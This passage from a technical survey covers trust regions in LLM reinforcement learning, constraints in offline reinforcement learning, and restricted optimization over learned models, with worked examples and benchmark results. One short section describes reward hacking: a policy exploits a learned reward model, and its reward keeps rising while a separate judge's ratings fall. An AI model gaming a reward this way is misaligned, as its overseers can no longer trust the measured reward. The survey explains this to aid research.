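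All of these limits except PPO's limit on the rare token are far above what the bound allows. Qi and colleagues used the total variation limit of 0.2 in four of their five largest experiments. At that setting, DPPO permits every fall in probability that PPO permits, even for the most common tokens. Its advantage over PPO in those experiments must therefore come mainly from allowing larger probability changes for rarer tokens, rather than from tighter limits on common ones.

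One of their smaller experiments supports this reading. They used GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. When they removed clipping only for tokens with a probability below 0.1, the model learned substantially faster. The tokens that clipping blocked most often included numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Thus", which matter in a chain of reasoning.

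To test stability, Qi and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve at least some of the time, so a sound method should approach 100%. Methods without a trust region collapsed, even though each update changed the parameters very little. DPPO came close to 100%. The researchers then changed one of the unstable methods to block any update that would further lower the probability of a token from a poorly rated answer once that probability had fallen by at least 0.5. This alone prevented the collapse, although such updates never made up more than about 0.5% of the total. With a threshold of 0.8, training still collapsed.

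In the five larger experiments, on models with 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and reached higher scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition.

### Projections, penalties and adjustable limits

*TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) replaces clipping with a projection that enforces a KL limit for each token. If the new distribution over next tokens is too far from the old one, TROLL substitutes the closest distribution that meets the limit, which is a weighted geometric average of the old and new distributions. Suppose there are only two tokens, and an update changes their probabilities from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.80 and 0.20. With a KL limit of 0.05, the projection would return about 0.945 and 0.055. To save memory, TROLL keeps only the most likely tokens. Five to ten of them usually hold 99.999% of the probability.

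On held-out mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO scored 64.0% with clipping and 69.1% with TROLL. With PPO, replacing clipping with TROLL raised the score from 60.2% to 71.5%. GSPO, a variant that computes ratios for whole answers, failed completely with clipping but reached 70.6% with TROLL. Gains from TROLL were typically 3 to 10 percentage points in mathematics and 7 to 18 in programming. Becker and colleagues tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, but no mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token.

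Even here the KL limit isn't strict. The projected distribution satisfies it, but the unprojected network produces the next batch of answers. An extra term in the objective pulls the network toward the projection but doesn't guarantee that the two match.

*BandPO* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) keeps clipping but calculates a separate range for each token from a single limit on divergence. PPO's usual range lets a token's probability rise from 0.08 to only 0.096, while a total variation limit of 0.1 lets it rise to 0.18. The paper tests a KL limit of 0.05 on four models and averages each model's scores on three mathematics competitions. BandPO raised the average from 17.6% to 22.0% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 49.0% to 51.4% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Limits of 0.03 and 0.10 gave lower averages for both.

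BandPO's range is narrower than PPO's for common tokens, and when the researchers widened it for those tokens, the average score fell on all four models, by 0.2 to 1.5 points. This is some evidence that common tokens need tighter control, but DPPO did well with a limit that barely controls them. The two groups used different models and training data, so these results don't show how tight the limit should be.

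A drawback of both clipping and DPPO is that once a token is past the limit, they stop pushing it but don't bring it back. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, replace DPPO's cutoff with a smooth penalty, so that each token contributes

rA − |A| π(a|s) (r − 1)² / (2δ).

For a good token, this is highest when its probability has risen by δ, and for a bad token, when its probability has fallen by δ. Beyond that point, the update reverses direction. In six settings, this method matched or beat the best alternative. The paper gives the threshold in these experiments as 12.5. If that is the δ in the formula, no token could reach it, because a probability can't change by more than 1. The penalty would then change each token's contribution by at most 8%.

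Yao and colleagues also tested training without a trust region. Accuracy dropped in three of the six settings, in one case from 0.25 to 0.17. In some of the others, training without one worked well, and adding clipping or a hard cutoff made the result worse. A trust region thus protects against occasional collapse, but a poorly shaped one can make results worse even when training would not have collapsed without it.

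### Sampling and training engines

All of these bounds compare the new policy with the policy that produced the data, which is easy to misidentify in language model training. Developers usually generate answers with one program, optimized for speed, and compute updates with another. Even with identical parameters, the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token because of rounding and implementation differences. The policy that produced the data is the one defined by the sampling program's probabilities.

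It is common to recompute the old probabilities with the training program and measure the trust region from those. When Qi and colleagues made only this change to a stable version of DPPO, the gap between the training and sampling programs' probabilities grew until performance collapsed. The trust region was keeping the new policy close to a policy that hadn't produced the data. Using the sampling program's own probabilities avoids the problem and saves about a quarter of the training compute.

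The gap can be wider when developers store numbers in only eight bits to save time and memory. In eight-bit tests by Yao and colleagues, methods that limit the ratio often collapsed before reaching a reasonable score.

### Measured and intended reward

Every formula in this section concerns the reward measured in training. If a step meets the theorem's conditions, the expected value of that reward doesn't fall. The proofs work for any reward function, so they can't show that the reward reflects what people want. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the measured reward is close to what people want. But when the reward comes from a model trained to predict human preferences, the policy can raise its reward by finding answers that this model overrates.

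A limit on each step does little to prevent this, because the trust region moves with the policy. With a total variation limit of 0.2, five rounds can take a token's probability from almost 0 to almost 1. The trust region keeps the surrogate accurate at each round, but it doesn't keep the policy near the answers the reward model was trained on. To keep the policy near those answers, developers often add a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy.

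Qi and colleagues saw the difference when they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a learned reward. After 150 steps of DPPO, the reward was 51.3, compared with 36.7 for GRPO. The DPPO model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a separate test in which an automatic judge compares answers, had risen from 59% to 81%. By step 450 the learned reward had reached 70.3, but the later versions scored lower on AlpacaEval than the version from step 150.

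## How does offline reinforcement learning stay within recorded data?

The methods in the previous section collect new data after every update. Offline reinforcement learning learns a policy from a fixed log of past decisions, such as treatment records or recordings of human drivers. It cannot try anything new, so errors that new data would have corrected stay in the model.

### How one wrong value spreads

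Most offline methods learn a function Q(s, a), which predicts the total discounted reward from taking action a in situation s and acting well afterwards. Each record in the log holds a situation s, the action a that someone took, the reward r and the next situation s′. Training moves Q(s, a) toward the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′, and γ is the discount. The log contains s′, but for most actions a′ it has no record of what happens next. For those actions the network's value is a guess, and the maximum tends to pick a guess that is too high.

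Suppose the recorded action in s′ is worth 10, while an unrecorded one is worth 0 but gets a value of 30 from the network. With γ = 0.99 and no rewards along the way, the target one step earlier is 29.7, and ten steps earlier it is still 27. All the actions along this path are in the log, and all of them now have inflated values. Kumar and colleagues, who proposed the support threshold ε described in the first section, write this as

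ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ max E[ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′)],

where ζₖ is the total error after k rounds of updates, δₖ is the error added in round k, and the maximum is again over a′. Training reduces δ only for recorded actions.

The inflation can also compound. For example, a situation that always leads back to itself and never gives any reward has a true value of 0. If the network always rates some unrecorded action 10% above the recorded one, and the discount factor is 0.99, each round multiplies the recorded action's estimated value by 0.99 × 1.1 = 1.089. After 100 rounds, an initial error of 1 has grown to about 5,000. A system that could act would soon try the overrated action and find that it gives no reward.

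In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) call this extrapolation error. They demonstrated it in three tests on a simulated one-legged robot, using DDPG, a standard algorithm that can in principle learn from any policy's data. The first test used a log of everything a DDPG agent had experienced in a million training steps, with a lot of random noise added to its actions to cover many possibilities. The second used a log from an expert. In the third, two agents trained side by side on the same growing log, but only one of them chose the actions in it.

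In all three tests, the agent that could not act did much worse than the one that had produced the data, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. The side-by-side test is the most informative because both agents had the same algorithm and data, but only the one that acted could test its own overestimates. A large gap in performance appeared in every trial.

A larger log doesn't solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues trained another standard algorithm on expert data for a simulated running robot. At every log size they tried, the predicted values were enormous but the actual rewards were negative. Unrestricted learning often did well on data from a random policy, which takes every action. This suggests that the problem comes more from missing actions than from too few records.

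### Choosing among likely actions

The remedy that Fujimoto and colleagues proposed, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), starts with a generative model G that imitates the log's choice of actions in each situation. BCQ draws n actions from G, adjusts each by at most Φ to raise its value, and takes the best:

π(s) = argmax Q(s, aᵢ + ξᵢ), with aᵢ drawn from G(s) and |ξᵢ| ≤ Φ.

BCQ takes the maximum in its training target over the same few candidate actions it chooses from when acting. It samples n candidates from a model of the recorded actions and adjusts each by at most Φ. BCQ only imitates the recorded actions when n = 1 and Φ = 0, and it approaches unrestricted Q-learning as n and Φ become very large.

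Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, in small problems where each action has one fixed result, a version of Q-learning limited to recorded actions finds the best policy that stays within the log. From any recorded starting point, that policy is at least as good as the one that produced the data. If results vary by chance, an exact guarantee may need infinitely many records.

In the paper that introduced it, BCQ was the only method tested that matched or beat the data-collecting policy on every task. It did much better than a demonstrator that had chosen actions at random 30% of the time. But *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that when all the data came from a single policy, existing offline methods did not beat that policy.

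### When the best action makes up 5% of the log

Suppose that in some situation, the log contains action A 5% of the time and action B 95% of the time, like the right and left turns in the first section, and that A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. The table shows the highest probability of A allowed under several distribution constraints and support constraints. The distribution constraints limit the KL divergence from the new policy to the behavior policy.

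| Rule | Highest probability of A |
|---|---|
| KL limit of 0.01 | 0.08 |
| KL limit of 0.1 | 0.17 |
| KL limit of 0.5 | 0.38 |
| KL limit of 1 | 0.56 |
| KL limit of 3 | 1 |
| Support threshold of 1% | 1 |
| Support threshold of 10% | 0 |

Since A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, these numbers are also the policy's highest possible expected rewards. The support constraint allows either the full reward or none, depending on the threshold. It also doesn't protect against lucky results like those in the first section's thousand-action problem, since 20 records of this situation would probably include A only about once.

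BCQ falls between the two types. If we ignore its small adjustments, it picks A whenever A is among the n candidates. It therefore picks A 5% of the time with one candidate, 40% with ten and 99% with a hundred.

Kumar and colleagues designed their method, bootstrapping error accumulation reduction (BEAR), as a support constraint. It limits the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance that one can calculate from samples alone:

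MMD² = mean k(x, x′) − 2 mean k(x, y) + mean k(y, y′).

Here x and x′ are actions from the log, y and y′ are actions from the new policy, and k measures how similar two actions are on a scale from 0 to 1. BEAR maximizes the learned value while keeping the average MMD below 0.05.

MMD is only a rough substitute for a support constraint. For a policy that always picks A, the exact MMD² is 1.8 × (1 − k(A, B)), which is far above the limit unless A and B are almost the same. Kumar and colleagues argue that with few samples, MMD depends mostly on the range of the actions and less on their frequencies. Four or five samples worked best in their tests. But 81% of the time, four samples from this log include no A, so BEAR probably still discourages a rare action. On data from a half-trained policy, BEAR beat BCQ by a wide margin, and MMD worked better than even a hand-tuned KL limit.

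### Lowering the values of unseen actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves the policy free and changes the values instead. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train Q to minimize the average over the log of

α [ ln Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_log) ] + ½ (Q(s, a_log) − target)²,

where the sum runs over all actions and a_log is the recorded one. The logarithm is close to the highest value of any action, so minimizing it pushes down whichever values are highest. The next term raises the values of recorded actions. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, explains, the squared error anchors the recorded actions, so the push mostly affects the others.

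If α is large enough, the policy's predicted average value is provably no higher than its true value, although single actions may still be overrated. The proof covers tables, linear models and some neural networks, but not deep networks in general. In tests on three logs from the one-legged robot, CQL's predictions were 7 to 43 below the true values, while BEAR's were 4 to 1,399 above them. Another common form of pessimism, which takes the lowest value from 20 separately trained networks, gave predictions that were 2,470 to 885,000 too high.

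CQL needs no explicit rule about the policy, but Kumar and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to subtracting α times the following penalty from the reward estimated from the log:

D = Σ π(a|s) ( π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1 ),

where π is the new policy and β is the behavior policy. D is zero if π copies β, so CQL works as a distribution constraint. In the 5% example, D is 19 for a policy that always picks A and only 0.05 for one that always picks B. With α = 0.1, the best policy for this single decision picks A 29% of the time, and it picks A every time only if α is 0.025 or less.

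CQL did far better than its predecessors on logs that mix random and expert behavior. For the one-legged robot, it scored 110.5 and the best earlier method scored 11.1, on a scale where 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. But *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that CQL performs worse as the random share of such a mixture rises, as one would expect from a penalty on rare actions.

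### Adding imitation

A year later, Fujimoto and Gu obtained good results with a much simpler change. Their paper, *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), adds one term to TD3, an improved version of DDPG. The resulting method, TD3+BC (BC stands for behavior cloning, or imitation), picks the policy that maximizes the average of

λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a_log)².

The weight λ is 2.5 divided by the average size of Q, so the balance doesn't depend on the units of reward. On 15 simulated robot tasks, TD3+BC scored a total of 979, compared with 764 for CQL and 595 for pure imitation. Training took 39 minutes, while CQL took more than four hours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the formula to teach the trade-off between raising the value and staying near the data.

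The squared imitation term is smallest at the average of the recorded actions, which can lie outside the log's support because nobody ever took that action. If half the drivers in a log pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the imitation term is smallest when the policy drives straight into the obstacle. Only the value term can then move the policy to one side.

### Using only recorded actions

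Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine introduced in 2021, never asks for the value of an unrecorded action during training. Han, Afifi and Marot (2026), in *PIQL*, summarize how it works. IQL learns a second function, V(s), by minimizing the average over the log of

|τ − 1(u < 0)| u², with u = Q(s, a_log) − V(s),

where 1(u < 0) is 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. The target for Q is then r + γV(s′), which contains no maximum. If τ = 0.5, V(s) is the average value of the recorded actions. A higher τ gives more weight to the better ones. In the 5% example, V is 0.05 for τ = 0.5, 0.32 for τ = 0.9 and 0.84 for τ = 0.99, so it approaches the value of the best recorded action without any guess about the others.

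IQL gets its policy by imitating the log, weighting each record by exp(advantage/T), where T is a chosen constant. This step works like a distribution constraint because A starts with its odds in the log, 1 to 19. The policy picks A 13% of the time with T = 1 and 89% of the time with T = 0.2.

IQL did well on AntMaze, a set of tasks in which a four-legged robot must navigate a maze and gets a reward only at the goal. In a comparison by Han, Afifi and Marot, IQL scored a total of 378 over six mazes, while CQL scored 304 and TD3+BC scored 164. They also found that IQL's results depend heavily on τ, and that the best value varies from one dataset to another.

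### Learning a simulator from the log

Another approach is to learn how the world responds to actions and then train the policy in simulation. MOPO and MOReL, both from 2020, train several networks on the log to predict the next situation. Inside the simulation, MOPO replaces the reward r with

r − λu(s, a),

where u is the model's uncertainty about the result. With a reward of 10, an uncertainty of 3 and λ = 2, the policy gets only 4. MOReL instead compares the networks' predictions, and if they disagree by more than a threshold, the simulated run ends with a large penalty. In the terms of the first section, MOPO uses a penalty and MOReL a hard limit. Both can fail if the networks agree on a wrong prediction, which is possible because they all learned from the same log.

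Methods of this kind have done badly on NeoRL2, a 2025 benchmark of seven tasks modeled on industrial control, nuclear fusion and medicine. In results compiled by Han, Afifi and Marot, MOPO scored a total of 93, compared with 426 for the recorded data, though it improved on the data in two of the seven tasks. Three newer methods with learned simulators, COMBO, MOBILE and RAMBO, also scored below the data, with totals of 369, 232 and −266. NeoRL2 has small logs, and its tasks include delays and outside disturbances that make the next situation hard to predict.

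### Support constraints since 2025

In *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Guo and colleagues (2025) built a small grid in which only one path leads to the goal and any wrong move ends the run. The behavior policy, which generated the data, took the right action less often as it got closer to the goal. A method that penalizes KL divergence learned a policy with the same decline. SPOT, a 2022 method intended as a support constraint, did well at first but failed near the goal, where most of the recorded actions were wrong.

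SPOT subtracts a multiple of −ln β(a|s) from each action's score. In the 5% example this term is 3.0 for A and 0.05 for B, so SPOT still penalizes A for being rare. Gao and colleagues replaced the logarithm with a step. Their method, Only Support Constraint (OSC), maximizes

Q(s, a) + λ · 1( ln β(a|s) > threshold ).

Every action above the threshold gets the same bonus λ, so the choice between them depends only on their values. In practice, a smooth but steep curve replaces the step, because training by gradients needs a slope. OSC estimates β with a diffusion model, the kind of density model described in the section on tests with many inputs.

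*PIQL* adapts IQL by setting τ automatically from the similarity between the new policy and the behavior policy. It also replaces IQL's weighted imitation step with one that depends less on how often each action appears in the log.

Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, let the training process choose the type of constraint. In their method, ACPO, the ideal policy is proportional to

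exp(Q(s, a)/α) · β(a|s)^(λ/α),

and the policy learns only from recorded actions. With λ = 0, frequencies in the log don't matter, so the rule is a support constraint. With λ = α it is a KL constraint, and a very large λ produces imitation. For α = 0.2 in the 5% example, the policy picks A 99% of the time with λ = 0, 89% with λ = α, 29% with λ = 2α and 2% with λ = 3α.

ACPO raises λ when the policy's actions are, on average, too improbable under the behavior policy, and lowers it when they are more probable than necessary. In training, λ often rose at first and fell later, which Han, Fang and colleagues attribute to the value estimates being least reliable at the start. ACPO adjusts λ automatically, but someone still has to set the limit on how improbable the actions can be.

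The next table gives total scores. The nine locomotion tasks and six AntMaze tasks come from D4RL, the standard collection of logs for simulated robots. The OSC scores are from Gao and colleagues, the PIQL and MOPO scores from Han, Afifi and Marot, and the rest from the ACPO paper.

| Method | Locomotion | AntMaze | NeoRL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | – | – | 426 |
| BCQ (2018) | 602 | 143 | – |
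| CQL (2020) | 698 | 317 | 397 |
| MOPO (2020) | – | – | 93 |
| TD3+BC (2021) | 677 | 164 | 449 |
| IQL (2021) | 693 | 383 | – |
| SPOT (2022) | 773 | 360 | – |
| OSC (2025) | 818 | 374 | – |
| PIQL (2026) | 739 | – | 472 |
| ACPO (2026) | 803 | 432 | 512 |

PIQL's AntMaze total of 500 comes from an older version of the logs, on which IQL scored 378. On the newer version, two methods that use diffusion models scored 451 and 445, slightly better than ACPO.

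The gains over the methods of 2018 to 2021 are large, but smaller differences in the table mean little. Gao and colleagues report an AntMaze total of 218 for CQL, while the ACPO paper reports 317 on the same version of the logs. The 15-point gap between OSC and ACPO is well within that variation. Progress is also uneven, and on one NeoRL2 task, a running robot with safety requirements, none of the 11 methods in the two 2026 papers scored as high as the recorded data.

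Benchmark scores may also make these methods look easier to use than they are. Fujimoto and Gu note that the CQL paper doesn't mention separate tasks for choosing settings, so they assume the settings were chosen with the test tasks in mind. Someone with only a log can't try several thresholds and keep the one that works best.

### Estimating the behavior policy

A log contains the actions people took, but not the probability of each action. In most real problems, each exact situation occurs only once, so the analyst has to estimate those probabilities from similar situations. This is especially difficult if several people or policies produced the data. "Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" therefore presents it as an advantage that CQL doesn't need such an estimate, while BCQ, BEAR and most other methods that restrict the policy do.

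An error in the estimate moves the boundary of the permitted region. Suppose the threshold is 1%. If the estimate gives 3% to an action nobody ever took, the policy may choose that action every time, and if it gives 0.5% to action A in the example, the policy can never choose A. OSC is more sensitive to such errors than SPOT because its bonus switches on or off abruptly at the threshold. When Gao and colleagues replaced their diffusion model with a variational autoencoder, an older type of generative model, OSC's results worsened on many tasks.

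Han and colleagues traced one such failure in ACPO. They estimated the behavior policy with both a simple bell-shaped distribution and a more flexible variational autoencoder. The results were similar on most of the nine locomotion tasks, but the autoencoder led to clearly lower scores on two walking-robot tasks. When the researchers added noise to recorded actions, the autoencoder didn't lower the probability of the altered actions enough, which weakened the constraint. Both methods depend on accurate estimates for actions that aren't in the log.

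### Unfamiliar situations

A rule about actions also doesn't directly limit the situations the policy reaches. Suppose a log contains a million runs of ten decisions each, and the behavior policy took a rare action 5% of the time at each decision, independently of the earlier ones. A policy that always takes the rare action satisfies a 1% support threshold at every decision. But only about six recorded runs contain the same first four choices, and probably none contain the same first five. If those choices lead to a new situation, the log has no information about what to do there. The estimated behavior policy is also a guess in that situation, so comparing actions with it gives little protection.

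A policy in use may reach situations missing from the log. This problem may not show up in training, because the updates in methods such as CQL use only logged situations. Fujimoto and Gu ran each trained policy ten times and compared its worst score with its average. Scores usually varied little for policies trained with new trials but varied a great deal for offline ones, even with TD3+BC, which always takes the same action in the same situation. Fujimoto and Gu suspect that the offline policies were reaching situations missing from the log, and they warn that a good average score can hide very bad runs.

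Restricting the policy to complete recorded runs would be too strict. The AntMaze logs, for example, contain no complete run that is optimal, so a good policy has to join pieces of different runs. It can do this if the pieces meet in a situation that the logs cover.

Some methods deal with unfamiliar situations indirectly. BCQ trains two value networks and gives more weight to the lower of their estimates, which tends to penalize actions that lead to situations where the networks disagree. MOPO and MOReL check every step of a simulated run, so they can penalize a sequence of familiar actions that leads somewhere unfamiliar, as long as they can detect that the learned simulator is uncertain there. In the BEAR paper, Kumar and colleagues suggest restricting how often the policy reaches each situation instead of restricting its actions. They expect this to be less conservative, particularly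 when several policies produced the data, but they leave designing such a method to future work.

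## How are learned models restricted when they are used to design things?

The methods in the previous section learn a rule for making many decisions, but designers of molecules, materials and industrial processes often need only one design. They train a model on past designs, use it to search for the best new one, and build that. An error can't spread from one decision to the next, but the result depends entirely on the model's accuracy on that one design.

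### A network inside a solver

Planners often use mixed-integer linear programming, in which a solver handles linear conditions on variables, some of which must be whole numbers. Fang and Serra (2026) explain in *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* how to include a trained network in such a problem. This helps when part of the problem has no known formula, or has one that is too difficult for the solver. They list uses including catalysts, turbine blades, wind farms and molecules with a desired boiling point.

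In the networks they recommend, each unit computes a weighted sum g of its inputs and passes on h = max(0, g). The solver receives this rule as

g = h − u, 0 ≤ h ≤ Hz, 0 ≤ u ≤ U(1 − z), z = 0 or 1,

where H and U are constants at least as large as h and u can ever be. If z = 1, then u must be 0, so h = g. If z = 0, then h must be 0 and g can't be positive. The network's weights stay fixed while the solver chooses the inputs.

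With N units, the solver may have to examine up to 2^N combinations of z, which may take too long for a large network. Given enough time, it can prove that no permitted input has a higher prediction than the one it found. This also makes it very good at finding overestimates that a weaker search might miss.

To measure the effect, Fang and Serra invented a revenue function for a firm dividing its advertising budget among eight channels. They generated noisy data from the function and trained 1,900 networks of different sizes. For each network, they found the budget with the highest predicted revenue and then computed its true revenue. The prediction was usually too high, but larger and more accurate networks tended to overestimate less and lead to better budgets. Among networks more accurate than every smaller one, the correlation between prediction error (on a logarithmic scale) and true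 revenue was −0.95. With less efficient networks included, it was −0.79. Accuracy on ordinary test data was thus a useful but imperfect guide to how good the chosen budget would be.

### Writing the data's boundary as constraints

More accurate networks reduce the problem without removing it, so many researchers also restrict the inputs. *Optimization with Trained Machine Learning Models Embedded* (2022) lists three ways to do this: a convex hull, a one-class test, and a penalty for distance from the data. For a hull around data points x₁ to x_N, the solver gets extra variables λ₁ to λ_N and the conditions

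x = Σ λᵢxᵢ, Σ λᵢ = 1, λᵢ ≥ 0.

All of these are linear. If the hull is too restrictive, the designer can let x lie up to a chosen distance ε outside it.

Using an isolation forest as a constraint requires a binary variable for each box that a tree cuts out of the input space. The variable is 1 if x lies in that box and 0 otherwise, and exactly one variable per tree must be 1. Removing every box made by d or fewer cuts then rules out points in sparse areas. A single tree can exclude a point here, whereas an ordinary isolation forest averages over its trees.

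*Careful! Training Relevance is Real* (2022) introduced this constraint, compared it with five other restrictions, and found it generally the most accurate. Later tests in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, where Zhu and Burer propose another restriction, didn't confirm that ranking.

### A hull around inputs and outputs

Zhu and Burer draw the hull around the inputs and the measured results together. Suppose the farmer from the first section has tried x = 0, 3, 5 and 8, with gains of 0, 21, 25 and 16. The best-fitting straight line is 7.5 + 2x. A hull around the inputs alone permits any x from 0 to 8, so the optimizer picks 8, where the line predicts 23.5 but the true gain is 16.

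The new rule treats the four results as points in a plane and requires x and its predicted gain to form a point inside their hull. On the right, the hull's upper edge runs from (5, 25) to (8, 16), and the line crosses it at x = 6.5. The optimizer stops there, with a predicted gain of 20.5 and a true gain of 22.75.

The rule rejects a prediction that is better than every weighted average of past results whose inputs average, with the same weights, to the proposed input. When the goal is to maximize the output, this means that no permitted prediction can exceed the best recorded result. The true value can be higher than that, but in this example the farmer would have done better to repeat the trial at x = 5.

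Zhu and Burer tested four restrictions on seven standard functions with 2 to 10 inputs. In 37,800 experiments, they fitted three kinds of learned model to samples of 500 to 1,500 points with different amounts of noise. In each experiment, they searched for the model's lowest prediction and compared it with the function's true value at the same point. The table gives the median error for samples spread evenly over the search region. Errors are scaled so that 1 is the median error when each input only had to stay within its own range.

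| Function | Hull around inputs | Isolation forest | Hull around inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beale | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Griewank | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Peaks | 1.00 | 1.47 | 1.02 |
| Powell | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Qing | 0.61 | 1.20 | 0.41 |
| Quintic | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Rastrigin | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.68 |

The extended hull had the smallest error on six of the seven functions. Zhu and Burer followed the earlier paper's procedure, but the isolation forest beat the ordinary hull on only three functions, and on only two when the samples clustered around the true optimum. When the model was a neural network, a typical run took about 65 seconds with the isolation forest and less than half a second with either hull. On a function with 20 inputs, a run with the isolation forest could take more than half an hour. On that function, the ordinary hull's error was 9% of the range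 test's, and the extended hull's was 1%.

A model can accurately predict the performance of a poor design, so Zhu and Burer also measured how far the predicted optimal value was from the true one. On the Rastrigin function with clustered samples, the extended hull halved the prediction error at the chosen point but increased the error in the optimal value by 54%. The chosen design's true shortfall can't exceed the sum of these two errors, so keeping both small guarantees a good design.

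The conflict is sharper when the learned model describes a limit on the design. In one test, the optimizer had to go as far as possible in a given direction while staying within 1 unit of the center, using a network trained on noisy samples to estimate its distance from the center. The table shows how far the chosen points exceeded the limit and how far the predicted optimum was from the true one, both as medians of 100 runs and again relative to the range test. The enlarged hulls extend outward by 5% or 10% of the search region's diameter.

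| Restriction | Excess, 5 inputs | Optimum error, 5 inputs | Excess, 10 inputs | Optimum error, 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hull around inputs | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Extended hull | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.22 |
| Extended hull, enlarged by 5% | 0 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Extended hull, enlarged by 10% | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.40 |

The extended hull kept the typical design within the limit but made it too cautious. Enlarging the hull by 5% improved the result without increasing the median excess, but that margin doesn't carry over to other problems. In a test with the prices of two competing products and a cap on total demand, the extended hull cut the median excess to 11% of the range test's, but its optimum error was almost 11 times as large. Enlarging that hull by 5% removed nearly all of the protection.

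Zhu and Burer also set avocado prices in eight regions of the United States, using a demand model trained on sales from 2015 to 2022. When the only restriction was a maximum price of $2.00, the solver chose that price in seven regions, for a predicted weekly profit of $45.84 million. The predicted profit fell to $39.51 million with a separate range for each price, $38.02 million with the ordinary hull, $34.37 million with the isolation forest, and $32.54 million with the extended hull.

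Nobody knows what profit any of these prices would really bring. Zhu and Burer point out that the lowest prediction, which is profit after transport and waste costs, is in line with the recorded average revenue of $31.10 million for an off-peak week. Comparing profit with revenue makes the extended hull's plan look closer to past experience than it is.

### Staying close to known designs

A hull makes little sense for proteins, which are strings of amino acids, because the average of two strings isn't a protein. Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, instead train a generative model on known designs. It gives every possible design x a probability p₀(x) and can also produce new designs. Their method, CbAS, looks for designs that are probable under p₀ and also likely to have the desired property. It starts with a search model q, which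 is usually a copy of p₀, and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of designs from q.
2. Predict the property for each design, and set a threshold at a chosen percentile of the predictions.
3. Give each design the weight [p₀(x)/q(x)] × P(property ≥ threshold), where P comes from the predictor.
4. Retrain q on the weighted designs.

The threshold rises gradually because few designs, if any, would reach the final goal at the start. If q produces a design ten times as often as p₀ would, the first factor cuts that design's weight to a tenth. Since p₀ never changes, the search can't drift away from the known designs in many small steps, as it can with a moving trust region.

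CbAS needs realistic estimates of the predictor's error. Suppose its errors are modeled as normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A familiar design with a prediction 5 below the threshold then has about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of reaching it, while an unfamiliar design with an implausibly high prediction seems almost certain to reach it. CbAS will favor the unfamiliar design unless it is more than 3.5 million times less probable than the familiar one under p₀.

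Brookes and colleagues tested CbAS on the brightness of fluorescent proteins. No dataset has measurements for every new protein a search might propose, so they fitted a separate statistical model to real measurements and treated its outputs as the true values. They then trained predictors on 5,000 proteins from the dimmest fifth of the data and gave CbAS and seven other methods the same search budget. Three methods that didn't use a model of known proteins found designs with high predicted but low true values. CbAS reached the highest true values, and the designs it rated higher were brighter.

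This shows that a model of known designs can help a search go well beyond the quality of its data without being misled by the predictor. It is weaker evidence about real proteins. The simulated truth is a model fitted to measured proteins, so its values for proteins unlike those are also extrapolations. It also can't show whether a new protein would fold. Such a benchmark is least reliable for the most unusual designs, which are the ones the restriction is meant to handle.

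### Lowering predictions where the search goes

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, avoid having to model the known designs. They change the predictor, in much the same way as conservative Q-learning changes the values of actions. During training they repeatedly take a recorded design and move it 50 small steps in the direction that raises the current prediction. The network then learns to minimize

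α [mean f̂(end points) − mean f̂(recorded designs)] + ½ mean (f̂(recorded design) − its score)².

Training lowers the model's predictions where the search tends to end up. To produce a new design, Trabucco and colleagues start from the best recorded one, take 50 steps uphill on the trained model's predictions, and return the end point. Because the climbs in training are the same length, the search should stay where the predictions have been lowered.

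If the network could fit every design separately, and the end points stayed fixed, training would subtract α(m/d − 1) from a recorded design's score, where m is the design's share of the end points and d is its share of the data. This has the same form as the penalty in conservative Q-learning. For a design missing from the data, d is zero and the penalty would have no limit. A real network can't lower such a prediction indefinitely, because the same parameters also have to fit the scores of similar recorded designs.

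A large α would keep the search from leaving the data at all, and a small one would have little effect. Trabucco and colleagues therefore adjust α during training so that, on average, predictions at the search's end points exceed those at recorded designs by at most a set amount, τ. With scores on a common scale, they set τ to 0.5 for designs described by continuous numbers and 2 for discrete ones such as proteins. They prove that, under several assumptions, the trained model doesn't overestimate the scores of designs near the data.

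The method gave the best result on four of seven tasks, which included designing protein sequences, robot shapes and superconducting materials. Overall, it outperformed the best earlier method by a factor of 1.16. The same two values of τ worked for all seven tasks but, as in offline reinforcement learning, a fixed dataset gives no way to check such settings on a new problem.

### Error bars for new designs

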